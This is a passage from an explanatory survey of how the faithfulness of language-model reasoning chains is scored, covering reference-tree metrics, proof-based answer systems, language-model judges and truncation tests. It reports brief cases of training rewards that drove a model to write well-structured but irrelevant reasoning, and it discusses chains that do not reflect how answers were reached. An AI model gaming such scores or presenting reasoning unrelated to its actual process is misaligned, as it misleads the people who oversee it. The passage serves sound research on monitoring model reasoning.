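- **Intermediates:** whether aligned conclusions have similar meanings. BLEURT, a trained model that rates the similarity of two sentences, has to give the pair a score above 0.28.

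The overall score is 1 if all three F1 scores are 1, and 0 otherwise. If a generated nail tree used the three correct facts and also "nails come in many lengths", its leaf precision would be 3/4 and its leaf recall 1. Its leaf F1 would be about 0.86, and its overall score would be 0.

The alignment allows for different wording and for premises in a different order, but not for a different grouping of the facts. Here is the nail tree with another valid tree for the same conclusion:

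| | Reference tree | Generated tree |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A nail is made of iron + iron is a metal → the nail is made of metal | Iron is a metal + metals conduct electricity → iron conducts electricity |
| Second step | The nail is made of metal + metals conduct electricity → the nail conducts electricity | A nail is made of iron + iron conducts electricity → the nail conducts electricity |

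Both trees use the same three facts, so leaf F1 is 1. The generated conclusion "iron conducts electricity" is drawn from the second and third facts, while the reference conclusion "the nail is made of metal" is drawn from the first and second. These two sets share one fact out of three, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/3. The program aligns the two conclusions because the reference has no other intermediate conclusion.

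The metric then compares the premises of each step. The reference's first step joins facts 1 and 2, but the generated tree's first step joins facts 2 and 3. In the second step, the reference adds fact 3 to the intermediate conclusion, while the generated tree adds fact 1. Neither step matches, so the step F1 and the overall score are both 0, although every step is valid. Dalvi and colleagues give a simpler case with the same result, in which the reference joins three facts in one step and the generated tree joins them in two.

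The score can also be too high. Step F1 compares only the labels of the premises, not the text of the conclusions. If the middle node in a copy of the reference tree were changed to "the nail is made of wood", step F1 would still be 1, and only BLEURT could detect the error. On 300 hand-scored pairs, BLEURT accepted 88% of the good matches and rejected 80% of the bad ones, so some wrong conclusions will pass.

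Dalvi and colleagues reported these results for their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. The F1 scores are percentages:

| Facts supplied | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Trees with an overall score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leaves only (Task 1) | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
| Reference leaves and distractors (Task 2) | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Sentences retrieved from the corpus (Task 3) | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

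When people rated 50 of the Task 1 trees, they judged 58% to be fully correct, compared with about 35% under the automatic score. Other models probably show a similar gap. Hong and colleagues inspected 100 generated trees that their own scoring model had rated highly and found that 61 were identical to the reference, 30 were different but valid, and 9 were invalid. Matching against the reference would have rejected about a third of the valid trees.

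In Task 2, the model matched the reference on 79.3% of one-step trees but on none of the 51 trees with six or more steps. The model makes more mistakes on long arguments, but there are also more ways to regroup the facts in a long argument, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes. A high overall score is good evidence that a tree is coherent, but a low one may mean only that the annotator arranged the argument differently. Leaf F1 is less affected by such differences and is useful for checking whether a system found the right facts.

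Liu and colleagues trained a generator using the comparison with the reference tree as the reward. Each step receives 1 if its premises match those of the aligned reference step and −1 if they do not, and earlier steps receive part of the reward for later ones. This encourages the model to reproduce the annotators' groupings of premises. Both steps of the alternative nail tree would receive −1.

By default, their system also settles the whole structure of a new tree before it writes the readable intermediate conclusions. During training, it joins the two chosen sentences with "and" in place of a conclusion. The written conclusions can earn a good intermediate score even though they played no part in choosing the steps above them.

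### Building the trees before choosing an answer

Some systems build trees before choosing an answer, so the answer isn't fixed in advance. For the nail question, a system might try to prove both "the nail conducts electricity" and "the nail does not conduct electricity", then return the option with the better proof. This is a serious attempt to rule out a model that simply recalls the answer, because the program that selects the answer has to use the trees.

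Creswell and Shanahan restrict the information used to produce the answer. Their selection model outputs the labels of statements rather than their text, which makes it very hard for the model to invent a fact. The inference model then draws a conclusion from those statements alone, without the question. After each step, a halter model checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter receives the conclusion and the answer options, again without the question, and picks the option closest to the conclusion. If the system runs out of steps, it answers "Unknown".

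Entailer, the system that Tafjord and colleagues built, works backwards from each option. A model proposes premises that would entail the option, then scores whether each premise is true and whether the entailment is valid:

proof score = product of the premise scores × entailment score

If a proof of a premise scores higher than the model's direct confidence in that premise, the system uses the proof's score. The system chooses the answer option with the highest proof score. Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs faithful because the answer follows from them, and truthful because the model itself rates the premises as true.

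FAME, from Hong and colleagues, works forwards from facts in a corpus. A controller model takes one option, the partial tree and the available facts as input, then proposes retrieving more facts, combining some of them, or stopping. The system uses Monte-Carlo planning to choose between actions. It tries up to 30 actions, scores the partial tree each one produces, and passes the best later scores back to earlier actions. This lets it choose a step that seems unpromising at first but leads to a strong proof.

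There is good evidence that the trees in these systems affect the answers. Entailer's model was uncertain whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but had high confidence that armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity, so the proof supported the conclusion. On one set of 500 science questions, Entailer and the same model answering directly each got 75.2% right, yet Entailer was wrong on 51 questions that the direct answer got right. If that count comes from the configuration with 75.2% accuracy, Entailer must also have been right on about 51 questions that the direct answer got wrong, and the proofs would have changed the answer on at least a fifth of the questions.

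FAME's accuracy also depends on how it scores its trees. It got 67.7% of the development questions right. Accuracy fell to 61.0% when Hong and colleagues stopped scoring the validity of steps, and to 52.9% when they stopped scoring whether the tree supports the option. FAME got 67.1% of the test questions right, compared with 53.1% for the best earlier system of this kind.

Creswell and Shanahan tested dependence more directly by giving their system facts from an unrelated question. Its accuracy fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. A model trained to write a proof and then an answer fell from 64.6% to 30.0%, and a version of Dalvi and colleagues' generator that also gave an answer fell from 50.0% to 23.0%. Creswell and Shanahan present the other two models' higher scores as a sign of cheating or chance. Chance could explain nearly all of both scores, since guessing among four options gives 25%. Their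 own system scored below chance because it could answer "Unknown", which is the right behaviour when the facts are useless.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Calling such a system faithful by construction implies both that its answer depends on the tree and that the tree shows why the system reached that answer rather than another. The architectures support the first claim to differing degrees, but they support the second much less.

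Creswell and Shanahan's design offers the firmest guarantee. When the halter picks an option, the question can influence the choice only through the final conclusion, the options and the earlier decision to stop. This comes close to Wang and colleagues' condition that the question should make no further difference once the chain is fixed. As Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge, the guarantee does not cover the validity of individual inferences. The trace can also include steps that contribute nothing to the answer, because the rules require each selected statement to come from the given facts or an earlier conclusion but do not require each conclusion to be used in a later step.

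The selection model and the model that ranks partial traces do receive the question. Suppose the nail facts also include "this nail has a thick plastic coating" and "plastic does not conduct electricity". A selection model that has learned to associate nails with conducting electricity could choose the three facts about metal and leave out the two about plastic. The inference model would then draw valid conclusions, and the halter would correctly match the last one to "yes". The answer would depend on the tree, but the selection model's existing association would have determined which tree was built.

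Their experiments can show this only to a limited extent. In the easiest setting, the system receives exactly the facts from the reference tree for the correct option, so someone who knew the answer has already done much of the selection. FAME answered 91.5% of questions correctly in that setting, 78.2% when Hong and colleagues added distractors, and 67.1% when it had to find its own facts.

In Entailer, the candidate answer shapes the tree from the first step, because the model generates premises to support it. This is less worrying than it sounds, since every option gets the same treatment and the proofs then compete. The problem comes when a premise merely restates the option. Suppose the model gives "the nail conducts electricity" a direct score of 0.90. It might then write this proof:

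- "Nails are electrical conductors", with a score of 0.90.
- "Electrical conductors conduct electricity", with a score of 0.99.
- The entailment, with a score of 0.99.

The proof score is 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.88. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first premise, which restates the hypothesis. If the proofs for the other options are similar, the ranking will reproduce the model's direct answers. Tafjord and colleagues attributed 20% of the 51 errors they analysed to near-repetitions like this. The proof is still faithful by their definition, because the system chooses the option with the highest proof score.

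FAME has a more direct route around the tree. It scores each option as follows:

option score = (tree score + controller's probability of "proved") / 2

The tree score measures whether the steps are valid and whether the tree's highest conclusion supports the option. The controller's probability is a separate judgement by a model whose input includes the option. Hong and colleagues trained the controller to output "unproved" for wrong options at every stage, including before its first step. This can teach the controller to detect options that look wrong, whatever the tree contains.

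With invented scores for the nail question, the effect could look like this:

| Option | Tree score | Probability of "proved" | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nail conducts electricity | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| The nail does not conduct electricity | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.475 |

The first option wins even though its tree is worse. The controller's judgement may well have a good basis, and it is correct in this example, but the tree does not show that basis.

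Hong and colleagues call a tree faithful if its conclusion supports the chosen answer, and they checked this by hand on 50 questions. FAME's trees met the criterion 82% of the time, so in nine cases the system chose an answer that its own tree did not support. Only 46% of the trees met the criterion and also had true facts and valid steps throughout. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT answered 92% of the questions correctly but produced a fully sound tree for only 14%. FAME's design made the arguments more coherent but the answers considerably less accurate.

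Tafjord and colleagues let Entailer openly bypass its proofs by choosing between its proof-based answer and the model's direct answer, whichever had the higher confidence. On their two datasets, the chosen answer was not the one with the best proof for 16.8% and 14.2% of questions. They accepted that this loses the guarantee, and it did not significantly improve accuracy. Anyone running a system like FAME could make a similar check by ranking the options on the tree score alone and counting how often the answer changes. That would show how much the controller's separate judgement affects the answer, but it would not reveal a preference that had already shaped the trees. Detecting such a preference requires intervening on the tree-building process.

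## Scoring chains with a language-model judge

Few questions come with a reference tree, and ReCEval's entailment score works well only if a program can split each step cleanly into premises and conclusions. A language-model judge avoids both problems. An evaluator gives a general-purpose model the question, the chain and a rubric (a list of criteria with marking instructions), and the model returns its marks. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats, in which the judge gives a verdict on the whole chain, looks for the first faulty step, or assesses each step with the question and earlier steps as context.

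Their 2025 survey also sorted the field's overlapping terms into four criteria, which some newer rubrics have adopted:

| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It agrees with the facts in the query | "The nail is made of copper." |
| Validity | It contains no error of logic or calculation | "The nail is metal and metals conduct, so the nail does not conduct." |
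| Coherence | Earlier steps supply what it presupposes | "Since the nail is metal, it conducts", as the opening step |
| Utility | It helps to reach the correct answer | "Nails come in many lengths." |

The opening step in the third row is valid because the facts in the question imply that the nail is metal. It fails only on coherence, because no earlier step establishes this. How much a chain has to spell out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "a part of something is present in that something", which Dalvi and colleagues marked as necessary and a later team marked as unnecessary.

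Utility can mean that a step belongs to a known correct solution, or that a solver who has reached that step is likely to get the correct answer. Both meanings concern the step's value to a solver, so "The nail is made of metal" has the same utility in both nail chains, although only the deriving model used it.

### Asking a judge for a "faithfulness" mark

Some rubrics include a criterion called faithfulness. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to mark chains from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The judge received the question, the model's full response and the correct answer. The reasoning score is the average of (mark − 1) / 4 over the four criteria, so a chain with marks of 5, 5, 5 and 4 scores about 0.94.

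Their rubric defines faithfulness as internal consistency, adherence to logical rules and focus on the problem, "without hidden shortcuts or leaps". The recalling nail model takes such a shortcut, but its chain contains no sign of it, and a judge can deduct marks only for shortcuts that leave a visible gap in the argument.

In one of their examples, the task is to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. The model first found a common factor of 4 and gave 15 as its answer. It then expressed doubt, factorised both numbers, found 12, repeated the work in two more ways and ended with the correct answer, 23. The judge gave this chain 2 out of 5 on every criterion, including faithfulness. The chain deserves a low mark as writing, but its stated answer changed from 15 to 23 after a written calculation, which is some reason to think the calculation mattered. A tidy three-line solution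 to another problem got full marks but offers no such evidence.

Phi-4-Reasoning, another model they tested, often wrote a short correct solution followed by a long stretch of repeated text. In one such case, the judge scored the chain 2 for faithfulness and 5 for factuality. The repetition makes the chain worse to read, but it provides little evidence about whether the solution before it produced the answer.

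Pathak and colleagues filtered the chains by sampling 16 per problem and keeping the 10% in which the generator was most confident, judging by the probabilities it gave to its least certain tokens. They used this information from the generator only to choose which chains to rate. The filter changed the ranking of their nine models considerably. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy but came seventh on the filtered score, while a much smaller model rose from eighth to second. The filtered ranking is useful to someone who plans to act on a model's most confident outputs.

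To validate the judge, ten people marked 500 chains using the same rubric. The judge's marks were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The first figure reflects a lenient standard, since two people choosing marks uniformly at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as people do. It cannot validate faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the human markers, like the judge, had only the text.

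*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a simpler mark of 0, ½ or 1. A response gets 1 if its chain is coherent and logically supports its answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so both nail models would get 1. The judge is OpenAI's o3, and its chance-corrected agreement with two other judges was 0.752 and 0.649 on only 16 outputs. A low mark can be informative about causal fidelity, because if the chain supports one answer and the model gives another, the model has probably not followed the chain.

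### Whether separate marks measure separate things

The criteria in a scoring rubric may not measure separate qualities. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, Pathak and colleagues found that scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98. The fourth criterion, factuality, correlated with the others at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four criteria, with a correlation of 0.994.

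*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a stronger judge and a different rubric. The paper mainly studies how typing errors and other superficial changes to a question affect a model's accuracy, but it also reports GPT-5's ratings of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning. GPT-5 gave marks out of 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer and overall quality. All the marks correlated at 0.9 or more, so the paper used only the overall one.

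Two likely explanations are that good chains tend to be good in every respect and that the judge bases every score on one overall assessment. Both judges were given the correct answer, which could add to the second effect. Romanou and colleagues removed the model's final answer and instructed the judge to ignore correctness, but a judge can often infer that answer from the chain.

Chains that are deliberately good in one respect and bad in another can help distinguish between the explanations. For *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026), Langner, Pihulski and colleagues had a model rewrite sound chains in childlike language, replacing details and calculations with vague filler. A judge that marked each step separately gave these chains 91.4 out of 100 for coherence but only 65.8 for validity. Judges can therefore distinguish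 some criteria when a chain's quality clearly differs between them. Anyone who wants to report separate marks should first run a similar check on their own judge, because reporting a single overall score is more honest if the marks always move together.

### Testing judges on broken chains

C2-Faith, a benchmark by Mittal and Arike, is the most direct test of judges on this kind of task. They took 450 chains from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to math problems in which people have labelled each step. Every step in the selected chains was labelled as correct and as advancing the solution. The chains had 8 to 30 steps, with a median of 13.

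For the first set of tests, they chose one step at random between 30% and 90% of the way through each chain. A language model rewrote that step so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by reversing an inequality or swapping two quantities. The rest of the chain stayed the same. In one test, the judge received the chain up to and including the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. In another, it received the whole chain and had to find the faulty step.

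For the completeness test, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle region and asked for a score from 0 to 4. In a 13-step chain, the 70% condition removes six steps.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the illogical step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejected the original, sound step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Reported an error in the altered chain | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
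| Reported an error in the original, sound chain | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Named exactly the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Mean completeness mark with 70% of middle steps deleted | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected the most illogical steps, but it also rejected nearly three times as many sound ones as the other judges, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. False alarms matter most for whole chains, where even the best judge, o4-mini, reported an error in 40.4% of the sound ones. Suppose that 100 chains in a set of 1,000 contain an error like the planted ones. At the same rates, o4-mini would flag about 94 of them and 364 of the sound chains, so only about one in five flagged chains would have a real error.

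When judges named the wrong step, they tended to choose one that was too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge stops at the first suspicious step instead of reading on. When a judge detected an error, the step it chose was within two steps of the right one in 76% to 81% of cases, which is close enough to direct a human reviewer to the right part of the chain. Errors in ordinary prose were harder to catch than errors in formulas, at least for o4-mini, the judge Mittal and Arike analysed in detail.

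They also estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%, since the judges missed different errors. However, rejecting a step whenever any judge rejects it would also include every judge's false alarms.

The completeness marks were too high at every level of deletion. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, they stayed near 3 out of 4, while the reference mark averaged 2.17. The marks also ranked the chains poorly. The best correlation with the reference was 0.331, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was about zero at 10% deletion. ROSCOE had similar trouble with missing steps. A capable judge can probably fill in a missing inference and then fail to mark the chain down for omitting it.

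GPT-4.1 produced the reference marks with access to the complete chain and the deleted steps, so it may have marked more harshly than a fair reader would. Nobody checked its marks against human ones. Mittal and Arike also used a single prompt for each task, and all three judges date from 2025, so newer models with better prompts may well do better. The comparison between tasks is more likely to remain valid than the individual rates.

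The benchmark uses "causality" to mean step validity, so better results would not change what it measures. A perfect judge would always reject "iron is not a metal" in the nail chain, but that would not show whether the generator had used that step. Mittal and Arike cite earlier work to argue that steps that advance a solution tend to have a large effect on the answer, but they did not rerun the generators or measure this effect for the steps they altered. They distinguish their definition from agreement between a chain and the model's internal computation, which another benchmark tests by comparing judges with human labels.

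### Causal vocabulary for a judge's preferences

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses more formal causal language. It aims to correct for a model's tendency to rate its own writing too favourably. The method cuts a chain at some point, keeps the first part, and has a model write a new continuation with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. The judge then compares the original continuation with the flawed one. Both follow the same beginning and have a similar style, so a general bias towards the model's own style should not favour either.

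The score for "intra-chain faithfulness" is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original. Sun and colleagues multiply it by a consistency score, which measures the model's confidence, over several attempts, that the chain is enough to reach the correct answer. The two-step nail chain can be cut in only one place. If the judge picks the original over three of four flawed continuations there, and the consistency score is 0.96, the final score is 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72.

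Sun and colleagues describe the inserted flaw as an "instrumental variable", a statistical term for an outside influence that helps to isolate one effect from hidden factors. They present the first score as an estimate of an "average causal effect". They do intervene on the text, but they record the judge's assessment and leave any change in the generator's answer out of the calculation. The score therefore measures the effect of flawed text on a reader. This is true even when the same model is both generator and judge, because as judge it only assesses a finished text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot intervene directly on how the model generates the chain.

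FACT-E is therefore a coherence check with a sensible control for self-preference, and it has some practical value. Sun and colleagues used the full version to choose among chains sampled from GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 86.6%, compared with 78.7% for a single chain and 82.8% for a method that combines several sampled answers. On school arithmetic, accuracy was slightly lower than with a single chain, at 91.8% against 92.4%. As with ReCEval, better selection does not show that the arguments produced the answers.

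### Using the scores to train models

Developers can also use chain scores in training. They can keep only the best-rated chains as examples, or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring chains more likely.

Using a judge to select examples can favor chains that the models did not use. Suppose a developer has 500 nail-type chains from models that derived their answers and 500 from models that recalled them. If the derived chains contain more false starts, the judge might pass 250 of them and 400 of the recalled ones, so 400 of the 650 selected chains would be ones the models had not used to reach their answers. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way if recalled answers came with worse chains. The developer cannot tell which is happening from the judge's scores.

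Langner and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chains in a Polish dataset in three styles while leaving the questions and answers unchanged. The causal role of these chains is known, because the answers existed before the new wording and so cannot have been produced by it. The table gives the judge's marks out of 100 for samples of each version, followed by the average accuracy of two models after training on that version.

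| Version of the chains | Validity | Coherence | Utility | Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | Larger model (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on chains | – | – | – | 49.4% | 78.1% |
| Original | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.5 | 51.3% | 79.2% |
| Summarised | 87.3 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 46.3% | 69.9% |
| Childlike | 65.8 | 91.4 | 54.4 | 40.5% | 67.8% |
| Lengthened | 95.2 | 98.5 | 87.0 | 34.9% | 77.1% |

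The judge gave the lengthened chains the highest scores for validity and coherence, although their wording played no part in producing the answers. The lengthened chains were also much worse than the originals for training the smaller model, despite nearly identical scores. They gave the larger model its best results on the two reasoning benchmarks but lowered its overall average. High coherence scores are therefore an unreliable guide even to whether chains will be useful for training. With only four versions of the chains, it is hard to say which properties matter most.

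A reward puts more pressure on the text, because the model can keep adjusting its writing to raise the score. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this with a text-only score that uses a trained classifier and fixed rules in place of a prompted judge. The classifier labels each sentence by its role in an argument, such as evidence, claim, qualification or self-checking. The score is

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence.

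State validity measures how closely the labels of each sentence match a list of approved combinations. Transition coherence rises with approved sequences, such as evidence followed by a claim, and falls with others, such as one expression of doubt after another. The rules do not check whether anything is true. Replacing "iron" with "wood" throughout the nail chain would probably leave the labels and the score unchanged.

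Across 273 model-benchmark pairs, the average TRACE score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. This figure may be somewhat inflated because Kim and Yang chose the lists of good and bad sequences by testing which correlated best with benchmark accuracy.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic. The full reward was 2 points for a correct answer, plus the TRACE score, plus up to 1 point for length. Accuracy was 74.75% before this training, 77.86% after training on correctness and length, and 84.69% when the reward also included TRACE. On a separate set of science questions, adding TRACE raised accuracy from 57.93% to 59.90%.

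In preliminary runs without the reward for correctness, rewarding TRACE alone shrank the chains to a single claim and a little evidence. When the rewards were TRACE and length, the model wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant to the question. Both failures are easy to detect because they are visible in the text. Adding the reward for correctness reduced them, and Kim and Yang conclude that TRACE can guide models towards sounder reasoning.

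The accuracy gain is substantial, and the model may have achieved it by relying on better chains, but the reward does not require this. If both nail models write the same chain and the same correct answer, they receive the same points for correctness, TRACE and length. Rewarding correctness encourages a model to use its chain only when doing so makes the answer more accurate, which it does not on questions the model can already answer from memory. Kim and Yang did not alter the trained model's chains to test whether its answers depended on them.

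Training of this kind could also teach a model to leave out its false starts, even where they are useful evidence of how the answer changed. TRACE gives no credit for state validity to a sentence that only expresses a self-check, and Pathak and colleagues' judge marked down the chain that corrected 15 to 23. Pathak and colleagues note that models would need some optimisation pressure to exploit a weakness in their confidence filter, and that evaluation alone does not supply it. They also suggest that their score could become a training target, and training on it would supply that pressure.

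## What a score computed from text leaves undetermined

TRACE's inability to separate the two nail models is a limit of every text-only score, however good the scorer is.

### The same text gets the same score

As before, let *z* be the question, *x* the chain and *y* the answer. A text-only score is a function S(z, x, y), so if two models write the same chain and answer to the same question, they get the same score.

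Causal fidelity depends on more than these three texts. It depends on what the generator would have answered after some other chain, x′, which means on p(y | z, x′) for chains that the model never wrote. Here are some invented probabilities for the nail models:

| Chain placed before the answer | Deriving model answers "yes" | Recalling model answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| The chain as written | 0.96 | 0.96 |
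| A chain concluding that the nail is wooden | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| No chain | 0.50 | 0.96 |

A scorer receives outputs from the first row, where the models agree. The models differ in the other two rows, and filling those in requires running the generators again.

A stronger judge would still have only the same three texts. Giving it the correct answer or a reference tree wouldn't help, because those are also the same for both models. A judge that samples its scores might give one copy of the chain a 4 and the other a 5, but that difference would come from the judge's sampling.

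The argument applies to each kind of score described so far. The values below are the invented ones from earlier examples, and the nail tree serves as its own reference.

| Score | Value for both nail models | What could change the value |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE Faithfulness-Step | 0.91 | The wording, or the sentence encoder |
| ReCEval entailment | 0.94 | The premises and conclusions, or the NLI model |
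| ReCEval information gain | 1 bit | The steps, the answer, or the scoring model |
| Match with a reference tree | 1 | The facts or their grouping in either tree |
| Judge's mark for a coherent, supported answer | 1 | The text, the rubric, or the judge |

Pathak and colleagues' confidence filter is a partial exception because it uses the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own tokens. The filter could therefore keep one nail model's chain and drop the other's. But the recalling model may assign its tokens probabilities as high as the deriving model does, so these probabilities are not evidence that a model used its chain.

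By contrast, there is good reason to think that the trees in systems such as Entailer affect the answers, but that reason comes from how the program selects an answer, not from the quality of the trees. If another model wrote an identical tree after choosing its answer, the tree would score just as well, but there would no longer be the same reason to think it affected the answer.

### Putting the generator in the scorer's place

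Information gain measures an effect on an answer, but only on the scoring model's prediction of that answer. In ReCEval, the scoring model is T5-large.

Suppose that someone replaces T5-large with the generator itself and includes the question in the input, as it was when the generator first answered. The nail models now get different results:

| Steps supplied | T5-large, for either chain | Deriving model | Recalling model |
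|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Step 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Total gain | 3 bits | 0.94 bits | 0 bits |

Each row now gives the answer the generator produces from its chain up to that point, so the calculation has become a truncation test. It is no longer a text-only score, because it requires running the generator on the truncated chains.

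The input must include the question, which ReCEval's own calculation leaves out. Without the question, the recalling model would have nothing to recall an answer from, and its probabilities might rise with each step, just as the deriving model's do. Anyone who reports that a generator scored its own chain should therefore also report what else was in the input.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran a truncation test with the generator and then repeated it with an outside model. They sampled chains from four reasoning models on 60 GSM8K problems and 150 competition problems from a collection called MATH-500, and kept the 1,880 chains that ended in a correct answer. For each chain, they supplied the question and the first *k* steps, inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and made the model answer at once. If k* is the smallest number of steps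 that gives the correct answer, and the chain has N steps,

redundancy = 1 − k* / N.

A chain of 20 steps that yields the correct answer after 4 is 80% redundant. The outside model was GPT-4o-mini.

| Generator | GSM8K, generator re-answers | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini answers | MATH-500, generator re-answers | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
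| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Qwen3's chains are the least redundant of the four on both benchmarks when judged by GPT-4o-mini's answers. When judged by the generators' own answers, they are the second most redundant, almost level with QwQ's. Anyone who used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how much Qwen3 needs its steps would therefore get the ranking badly wrong.

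Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to rely only on the reasoning supplied and gave the generators no such instruction. They suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also have been able to answer many of these questions without any steps. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the shortest chain tested had one step. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median chain needed only its first step, and a test with no steps would have shown whether that step was necessary.

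On MATH-500, redundancy was lower for harder problems. For R1-Distill-7B it fell from 73.1% at the easiest of five levels to 46.1% at the hardest. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors did more damage on harder tasks.

Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time. This made the answer wrong for 0.9% of the steps tested on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K, and no model exceeded 8.9% on either benchmark. They conclude that more than 90% of individual steps are dispensable. They call the model that answers after a deletion "the judge", but the prompt they describe is the generator's own prompt with a note that one step is missing, so the generator seems to have re-answered.

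If two steps both state that the nail is metal, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged, but deleting both may change it. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that a chain would still work with 90% of its steps removed.

### Whether text can still predict use

A defender of text-only scores can accept this and reply that identical chains from different models are rare. Across thousands of ordinary chains, those that models used to reach their answers might read differently from those they did not use. A score could then predict causal fidelity without determining it.

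The reply is correct as far as it goes. Let F be the causal fidelity of a chain, and T the question, chain and answer together. The variation in F divides into two parts:

Var(F) = Var(E[F | T]) + E[Var(F | T)]

The first part is the variation that a perfect text-only score could predict. The second is the variation that remains among chains with identical text. The nail example proves that the second part can be greater than zero but doesn't establish its size.

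Even a perfect text-only score must give the same prediction for identical texts. If 80 of every 100 copies of the nail chain come from models that derive the answer, the best prediction for every copy is 0.8. That figure is useful for estimating an average but doesn't identify the 20 exceptions. It also depends on the mix of models. If a developer switches to a model that has memorised more about nails, the share might fall to 20 in 100 with no change in the text.

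In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tried to measure how much of this signal people can pick up. They took chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 GSM8K problems, removed one sentence, made the model rewrite a later one, and used a language model to judge whether the later sentence's meaning had changed. When rewriting, the model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause the change.

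Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question had four candidate sentences, exactly one of which had changed the later sentence when removed. As a hint, participants saw the start of the changed sentence. They picked the right candidate 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference.

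Agreement between participants was also a poor indicator of the right answer. At least half of them chose the same sentence on 25 of the questions, and that choice was right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

One example shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what it should find first. Another candidate looked like the obvious source because it gave the length of a sprint.

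Levy and colleagues measured a step's influence on what the model wrote next, which can change while the calculation and the final answer stay the same. A reader looking for the steps that support the answer might be more than 29% accurate. Accuracy was 37.8% for chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for chains from Qwen3-32B, so a reader's success may depend heavily on which model wrote the chain. All the problems were easy, and both models solved every one.

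Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, came closer to measuring influence on the answer. They used five open models and two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and the larger HARP. They kept only problems the model usually failed without a chain, a check missing from the redundancy study. They also removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, then cut each chain at the earliest point where the model could still answer correctly.

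The next stage was to remove as many of the remaining steps as possible. The model still had to give the correct answer in at least four of five attempts, and the shortened chain had to remain reasonably probable as something the model would write. Nikankin and colleagues tried three ways of deciding what to remove first:

- They ranked steps by a measurement inside the model of how strongly each step influenced the probabilities of later ones. This left 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset.
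- They removed steps in random order, which left 22% to 33%.
- They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the chain and rank the steps by importance, which left 31% to 43%.

Gemini's ranking left more steps than random order in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because with random order every step was a candidate for removal from the start. A plausible reason for the result is that Gemini's ranking kept steps that the argument needs, including ones that the generator could compute without writing them down.

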